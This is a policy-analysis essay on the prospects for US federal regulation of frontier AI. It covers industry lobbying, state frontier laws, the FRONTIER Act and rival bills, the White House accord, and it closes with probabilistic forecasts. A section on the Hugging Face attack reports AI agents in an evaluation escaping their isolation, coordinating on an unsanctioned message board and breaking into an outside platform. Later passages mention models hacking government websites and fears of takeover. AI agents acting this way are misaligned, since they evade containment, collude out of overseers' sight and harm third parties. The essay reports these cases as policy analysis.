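While Altman was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI was also lobbying to keep general-purpose models out of the "high-risk" category of the European Union's AI Act, TIME reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked it to explain how it deployed its systems safely. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that helps companies comply with the act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

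A company can sincerely want a federal law and oppose a state one, so OpenAI's objections to SB 1047 are weaker evidence of insincerity than Altman's 2025 testimony, in which he rejected a federal version of the regulation he had earlier requested. Anthropic has been more consistent, though it supported SB 1047 only after legislators had weakened the bill.

### Money and influence

Lack of money has not held back these requests. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has upped its lobbying efforts nearly sevenfold* (2025). Meta spent about $24 million in 2024.

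The larger sums have gone into elections, and AI companies' leaders have backed opposing sides. Leading the Future, a group that favours a single, light national standard, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its funders included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which opposes displacing state laws unless Congress passes stronger protections. The industry is more like the whiskey makers of 1900 than the DNA companies, which never paid for a sustained campaign.

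Critics see Anthropic's requests as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue under $500 million, so it was hardly a plan to crush start-ups. His reply is a good defense against the charge about start-ups, but such a rule could still burden a large competitor that had spent less on safety.

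For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials regard as the problem. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that protect the leading companies. The interviews describe the experts' concerns and can't show how often the influence works.

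Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal agency documents about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, the opposite of what would be expected if they were overwhelming officials with technical material. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments *alone* let companies capture regulators. The study does not cover private meetings or campaign spending, where companies have a clearer advantage.

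### Congress from 2023 to 2025

Two senators took up Altman's licensing idea within four months. In September 2023 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senior members of the subcommittee he had testified before, published an outline for an independent body to license advanced AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the outline at a hearing, but it did not become law.

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held private forums where senators met with technology executives and their critics. At the first, he asked who thought the government should play a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. In May 2024, his bipartisan working group published a roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and left most of the rules to the committees. The Associated Press reported "little follow up".

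In 2025 Congress came closer to blocking state AI regulation than to passing its own. The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium for the Senate. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Still, the Senate would not block state laws without a federal standard to replace them.

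The White House kept trying to block state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In March 2026 his administration called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and proposed that Congress stop states from regulating it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, children and consumer protection.

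### Laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws.

| State | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

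The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the three laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the audits.

State legislators had two advantages over Congress. One party controlled both chambers and the governor's office in each state, and 41% of members could not hold up a bill as they can in the US Senate. State legislators also did not have to decide whether to override another government's laws.

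The states also chose easier rules, and none of the three laws requires a licence. California's first bill was vetoed, and a milder second bill became law. Illinois then added audits to the same basic model.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The draft adopted California's thresholds. It covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that it also extended the Illinois idea of independent audits. A company that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

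The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, though not their use, for three years. Trahan's office said that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a leader of Public First, objected that this would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's state. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives there also criticised her. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption.

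The sponsors revised the safety provisions in seven weeks and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. It would displace state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The consumer group Public Knowledge then decided to support it, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

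Other critics were only partly satisfied. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* said the bill still displaced state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. States had raised the same concern about timing in chemical regulation.

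*What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects praise for the bill from researchers, think tanks and advocacy groups, but quotes no one who worked for a frontier AI developer. Trahan's office later listed "industry stakeholders" among the bill's supporters, so some companies may have backed it. Still, a public endorsement from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would have been better evidence that they wanted this law than another general call for oversight.

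The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some parts, to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Science Committee had already voted unanimously in June to put the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law, so there is no sign that it was blocking AI legislation.

The centre's budget is a more serious problem. Congress had given it up to $10 million for 2026, and the committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Office of Technology Assessment cost slightly more than $20 million a year in the 1990s, before adjusting for inflation. Obernolte proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. An office this small would struggle to carry out a detailed AI bill, even though Congress has people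 who can draft one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

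Supporters of regulation immediately cited the attack. When the FRONTIER Act appeared that month, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, pointed to an advanced system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September markup and new language on containing AI models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

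In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. Ten House members from both parties then asked their leaders to act on these "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) reproduces part of their letter. Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their own bill, citing rogue agents. But *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson signalled the House would not act before a six-week recess for the midterm elections.

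The attack moved the issue up the agenda, but Congress did not pass a law before the elections. Unlike in 1901, when people died of tetanus, there were no reported human casualties, and the direct victim was another technology company. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told the Associated Press. Congress did not lack draft bills, since the House members' letter also asked leaders to advance existing ones.

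### Disagreement over who should test the models

By September several groups of lawmakers had their own proposals, and they would give the work to different parts of the government.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal testing of advanced AI, including for loss of control | Energy Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Commerce Department |
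| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and power to block releases | In dispute |
| Warner's bill | Safety standards and access to models 45 days before release | New board in the Commerce Department |
| Lieu–Moran bill | A "kill switch" in powerful models | Homeland Security Department could order shutdowns |

Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill with the best chance of reaching the Senate floor. Their draft would have required companies to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would have let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and let companies challenge those decisions in court. This was close to the prior approval Altman had asked for in 2023 and rejected in 2025. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington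 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an account of Reuters' reporting.

Cruz had cancelled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said that he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait until after the election. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, was not part of the talks. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that she opposed displacing state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

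That same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. He thought it gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also insisted that a federal standard deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Warner could not have expected to win, because the bill did not have a number yet. But Cruz objected to the bill's terms, and he said he shared the concern about safety.

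The dispute over testing is partly about jurisdiction. Trahan wanted safety work in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus". In the 1920s, lawmakers similarly disagreed over whether civilians or the military should be in charge of aviation. But there is no good evidence that a committee chair has blocked an AI bill to keep control of the subject.

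### Trump's and Johnson's reasons

Trump treated the companies' request as suspicious. In a post on 14 September he asked when anyone had seen "the Leaders of an Industry call for Regulation" that could bankrupt them. He was right that industries rarely ask for rules they expect to ruin them, though they have often called for regulation. The meat packers and Philip Morris both expected to benefit from the regulation they sought.

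He called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and claimed the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and described AI and data centres as the greatest engine of economic development in history.

Johnson argued that the companies could slow down without a law. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September, adding that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. But a company that slows down alone may lose business to one that does not. His objection to a moratorium also did not apply to the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and reports but would not halt development.

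Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor of Warner's bill, also doubted the companies' sincerity, but he saw that as a reason to pass a mandatory rule. He asked whether firms approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

By November Trump's tone was milder. He said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

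### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with technology executives, including Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Trump and the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes it as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves.

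The commitments became more definite in December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Audits were part of Altman's original request, so the companies have voluntarily accepted some of what they asked Congress to require. This could make a law easier to write, because auditors will have experience and the companies will already be paying them. It also gives Johnson a reason to say that a law is unnecessary, as voluntary screening did for officials who dealt with synthetic DNA. A company that breaks its promise by leaving the accord does not violate any law.

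### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Most have called for stronger AI rules, but they have not agreed on a bill. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between those willing to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

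Rival plans have kept appearing. In October Cantwell released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for another bipartisan safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs and Beyer had signed the September letter with Obernolte and Trahan, so even members who wanted urgent action together were promoting separate proposals.

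Senate Democrats are also debating whether AI needs its own committee. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026). John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen on 19 November. He wrote that the race for majority leader was important because the Senate was moving too slowly on AI. He wanted the new committee to have "power and resources" but also to complement the existing ones (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026).

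Those two aims may conflict. A select committee that could only hold hearings would leave the Commerce Committee to write the bill, while one that could write the bill would take work from Commerce, where Cantwell, the senior Democrat, has her own plan. Similar rivalry kept Congress from creating an aviation committee in the 1920s. A select committee could still help if it got senators to settle which agency should test the models. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that the party was still debating how to proceed.

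Democrats were still calling for action in early December, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). By Hickenlooper's count, they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Any AI bill not enacted by 3 January will expire.

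## What the cases predict for frontier AI rules

The earlier requests had a median delay of about eight years. Sam Altman asked Congress to license AI models in May 2023, so an eight-year wait would end in May 2031.

That date is a weak guide, because the median comes from only seven cases, most of them known for stalling. The likely range around it, roughly 5 to 27 years, would put an AI law anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The projection also ignores the three years and seven months that the AI companies have already waited, which is longer than the toy makers waited for their law. Excluding the toy makers raises the median to about eight and a half years and moves the date to the end of 2031. Congress could also pass a disclosure law long before it grants Altman's request for licences, if it ever does.

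The chance of a law in the next Congress, which runs from January 2027 to January 2029, is easier to estimate. Six of the seven earlier requests had not led to a law after three years and seven months. Only one of those six, the aviation request, had led to a law by the age the AI request will reach in January 2029, a rate of 17%. The rate was similar among the 98 lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. Of the 68 still unchanged after two years, about 10, or 15%, changed in the next two.

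Published forecasts are vaguer. Neither of these two includes a number, so almost any outcome would fit them. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, said "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate." AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), the Reuters story that quotes him, still predicts steep odds for any bill while Trump is president. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

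### How the earlier causes of delay apply

Disagreement among producers held up the food law for decades, which suggests that an AI law will also be slow to pass. Leaders of AI companies disagree about state laws and are funding opposing election campaigns. In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described the Obernolte–Trahan draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it.

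Neighbouring industries could also slow a law. Pork producers fought the hen bill because they thought activists would target them next, and chip makers, investors and companies that build products on frontier models could reason the same way. Other industries may want stricter rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the interests that AI threatens. Ball, a policy researcher, fears that these interests will lobby for rules that protect their own work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review what an AI produces. Their support could drive away as many allies as it brought to a bill, as the doctors' support did with the food bill.

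AI is most like the chemicals case because of preemption, which for now suggests that a federal law will take longer to pass. State laws pushed chemical manufacturers and egg farmers to bargain, but the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a company can probably comply with all three without much trouble. If other states pass very different laws, companies will have more reason to accept a federal law on the states' terms.

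Lack of time has so far been a bigger cause of delay than committee disputes, though the new majority still has to decide which agency will test models and whether to create a select committee. In September, Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, doubted that an AI bill would get a vote before the recess and pointed to other priorities, Roll Call reported. Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, has named consumers' energy costs as a priority for 2027, so an AI safety bill will have to compete for time under Democrats too.

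A lack of expertise should have little effect on whether a law passes, because Congress has several drafts and can leave the details to an agency. It will affect what the law requires, because researchers do not yet agree on how to show that an AI model is safe.

Voluntary commitments suggest that a law will take longer to pass. Trump called the September accord "morally binding". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself before Congress codified some of the results. Officials chose voluntary guidelines for DNA screening in 2007, and Congress still has not made screening compulsory.

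Focusing events are the only factor on this list that clearly favours a fast law. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that by October 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies (*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, Newsweek, 2026). That distrust need not slow a law, because Democrats can write stricter terms than the companies want, as they did for toys. But public support may not be enough, since the telephone tax repeal was popular and still failed.

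### Differences from the earlier cases

A draft bill on cigarettes or hen cages could stay usable for years because the products changed slowly, but AI changes too fast for that. The Associated Press observed in December 2026 that two years earlier most people knew AI for simple tasks such as finding information and generating images, whereas frontier models now solve complex problems in many steps.

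Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, matching a $100 million model would cost $10 million after one year and $1 million after two, the length of one Congress. A law that covered only models costing more than $100 million would soon miss equally capable ones. Some limits based on computing power also missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training at a late stage. Ball would therefore regulate companies instead of individual models. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, because its duties vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

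Rapid progress in AI makes a law harder to draft, but it also produces more alarming incidents than a stable product would. The overall effect on when a law passes is unclear.

Competition with China will probably slow an AI law, although foreign trade helped several earlier laws. Meat packers needed inspection to sell in Europe, and makers of all-terrain vehicles wanted a standard that Chinese imports would also have to meet. An American toy standard covers imported toys, but an American rule on how to develop AI does not bind a laboratory in China. Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed China at a September hearing on AI hacking.

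Some Democrats want the US to lead in AI and regulate it at the same time. Senator John Hickenlooper said he wanted American frontier AI to be the best in the world, but pointed out that aircraft already must meet regulations before they enter service (Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). The argument about China is reasonable against a long review before each release, but much weaker against disclosure, which takes staff time without delaying a release.

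Secrecy makes it harder for public pressure to build. Anyone could see a crashed aircraft or a child with tetanus, but few outsiders can see what an unreleased model does in a company's tests. In October, House Democrats had to ask five companies to report cases of their AI tools acting in ways the designers did not intend, according to AsiaOne. Companies and security agencies have good reasons to keep some details private, since describing a weakness can help an attacker. But Congress will probably act more slowly if it learns of most incidents late or not at all.

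The small number of leading developers should make a law easier to pass. Congress can write rules for a handful of companies and exempt everyone else, which avoids the trouble that the toy law caused small producers. Ball adds that the government can oversee a few firms without hiring many more staff. But these companies are spending much of their money against each other, even though Olson's theory would predict an effective campaign from such a concentrated industry.

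Openly released models have no close parallel in the earlier cases. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Unlike a toy maker, a developer cannot recall its product once thousands of people have copied it. Ball notes that these developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that users can often remove the safeguards cheaply. In 2025 he thought that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change.

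A law that required every developer to monitor use could in effect ban open models, while a law that exempted them would leave a large gap in monitoring. A letter from Hickenlooper's Senate office (2026) calls for strong outside evaluation and for Congress to consider how best to promote open-source innovation, but doesn't explain how the two would fit together. A dispute over open models could also slow a bill, unless Congress leaves them for later.

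### Six conditional predictions

The chances in the table are rough judgements based on the earlier cases and on the politics of December 2026. A "binding law" is a federal statute that imposes safety duties on frontier AI developers. A "serious incident" is one in which AI kills people or does more than $1 billion of damage in the United States.

| Condition | Prediction | Chance | What would refute it |
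|---|---|---|---|
| No serious incident happens by the end of 2027 | Congress passes no binding law before January 2029 | 75% | A binding law passes anyway |
| A serious incident happens by the end of 2027 | Congress passes a binding law within a year of it | 60% | A year goes by without one |
| A binding law passes by January 2029 | It requires disclosure and outside audits but not a licence for every new frontier model | 80% | Developers need government approval before each release, or the law omits audits |
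| A binding law passes by January 2029 | It displaces state rules on catastrophic AI risks but leaves most other state AI laws alone | 65% | States may exceed the federal standard on those risks, or lose most of their other AI laws |
| A binding law passes while Trump is president | It is part of a larger bill | 60% | It passes as a separate bill |
| Companies keep the accord's promises through 2027, with no serious incident | Trump does not ask Congress that year to make them compulsory | 75% | He asks Congress to do so |

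If a serious incident has a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027, the first two rows imply that the chance of a binding law before January 2029 is 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 36%. That is roughly twice the rate in the earlier cases. A higher figure seems reasonable because Democrats will control both chambers, several bills already exist and voters are worried. Trump's opposition keeps the estimate from being higher.

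The 60% chance of a law after a serious incident is based on seven earlier scares. The tetanus deaths, the patent medicine articles, the *Shenandoah* crash and the toy recalls each preceded a law by about a year or less. The breast implant scandal, the contaminated spinach and Alice Webb's death did not lead to one so quickly. Four out of seven is 57%, which may be too high because scares that led nowhere are easier to forget. Mills also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

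An incident would probably affect the content of the law as well as its timing. The attack on Hugging Face has already prompted a call for containment rules in the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Josh Hawley has announced a bill to make companies liable for recklessly designed agents. A law written in a hurry may address the last accident thoroughly but barely cover a more dangerous one.

Disclosure and audits are the most likely requirements because they have the widest support. Both are in the FRONTIER Act, states have already adopted similar rules, and six companies have agreed to hire auditors. Representative Lori Trahan plans to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. Licensing would require officials to decide when a model was safe enough to release. In 1926, officials could examine an aircraft's design calculations, but AI has no equally settled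 test. Congress might still let an agency block a few unusually dangerous models, as the Senate's draft would have done.

Neither party can get everything it wants on preemption. Senate Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster, and Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz want a federal standard to deal with differing state laws. But Democrats are unlikely to give up state laws on children, privacy and fraud in return for a safety standard. The FRONTIER Act's compromise is to bar stricter state rules only where they concern catastrophic risks. The 2016 chemicals law also displaced state rules only on the uses and risks the federal agency had addressed. The largest remaining argument may be over whether state safety laws stay in force until the federal rules are ready.

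A veto would probably kill a separate AI bill. If every senator voted, an override would take 67 votes, at least 11 of them from Republicans. But Trump does not oppose every deal on the subject. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a bill that would make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, and he endorsed it, according to Gioino.

Mills suggested adding AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which would give them floor time and make them harder to veto. The tactic worked for meat inspection in 1906, but it failed for cigarettes in 2004, for hens in 2013 and for the freeze on state AI laws in 2025. The managers of a large bill tend to drop any part that threatens the rest. AI rules would survive only if enough Republicans could accept them, and in that case Trump might also sign them as a separate bill. That is why the chance in the table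 is only 60%.

The accord lowers the pressure for a law, but a company that missed its deadlines or hid a bad result could raise that pressure by giving lawmakers a specific example of a broken commitment. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim said that lawmakers increasingly understood that voluntary commitments would not be enough, Roll Call reported.

### Whether delay does harm

Ball argues that a central government regulator would handle frontier AI badly. Its officials would depend on the AI companies for technical knowledge, which makes regulatory capture more likely. He worries even more that a single agency with broad powers would give other industries that fear competition from AI one place to lobby for limits. He thinks elected politicians should settle those conflicts openly instead of passing them to a technical agency.

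Ball also doubts that an agency could do the work. Government adopts new technology slowly, and an AI regulator would need to use advanced AI itself. Companies might not trust it with sensitive information, and Congress might not pay for it. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The bureau had support from both parties but not enough money or modern computer systems. The department's AI testing centre seems to have the same problem.

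His own plan needs a new law, so his argument is not really for delay. Private bodies that the government authorised and oversaw would certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, so companies and the public would not depend on a single regulator.

Competition could also encourage certifiers to be lenient, since developers would prefer the easiest one. Ball's safeguards against this depend on government officials who can recognise a bad certifier. Those officials would need some of the money and technical skill that he doubts Congress will provide, though probably less of both than a full regulator would.

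The risk that early rules will be wrong is a better reason to wait. Congress needed three years to correct the toy law, and advances in AI have already made some limits based on computing power outdated. Congress can reduce this risk by giving a rule an expiry date, as the June draft did with its three-year limit on state laws.

The argument against waiting for a disaster is that the first one could be far worse than those that prompted the earlier laws. The tetanus outbreaks of 1901 killed about two dozen people, and Congress could prevent most later deaths by licensing the manufacturers. In his letter, Hickenlooper warns that AI could have "profound and irreversible" consequences, including war, blackouts and terrorism, and that each day without action brings them closer. In September more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that automating AI research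 could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. If they are right, Congress might not get a chance to pass a law after the first disaster.

The choice depends on what a law would prevent and what it would cost. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *D* the damage it would do, *r* the share of such disasters that a law would prevent, and *C* the law's yearly cost. Passing the law now is worthwhile if

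*p* × *r* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, the damage would be $1 trillion and the law would prevent one disaster in ten. Each year of delay would cost $1 billion in expected damage. If disclosure and audits cost six companies $50 million each, or $300 million in all, Congress should not wait. But a licensing system that held back $5 billion a year of useful AI would cost more than it saved unless it prevented at least half of the disasters.

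These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the yearly chance of disaster were below 0.3%, even the audits would cost more than they saved. Still, the comparison supports starting with cheap requirements, especially because audits and incident reports would help Congress judge whether licences are worth their cost. The accord may produce some of that evidence without a law. But a company could stop cooperating, and would have the most reason to do so when its auditors found serious problems.
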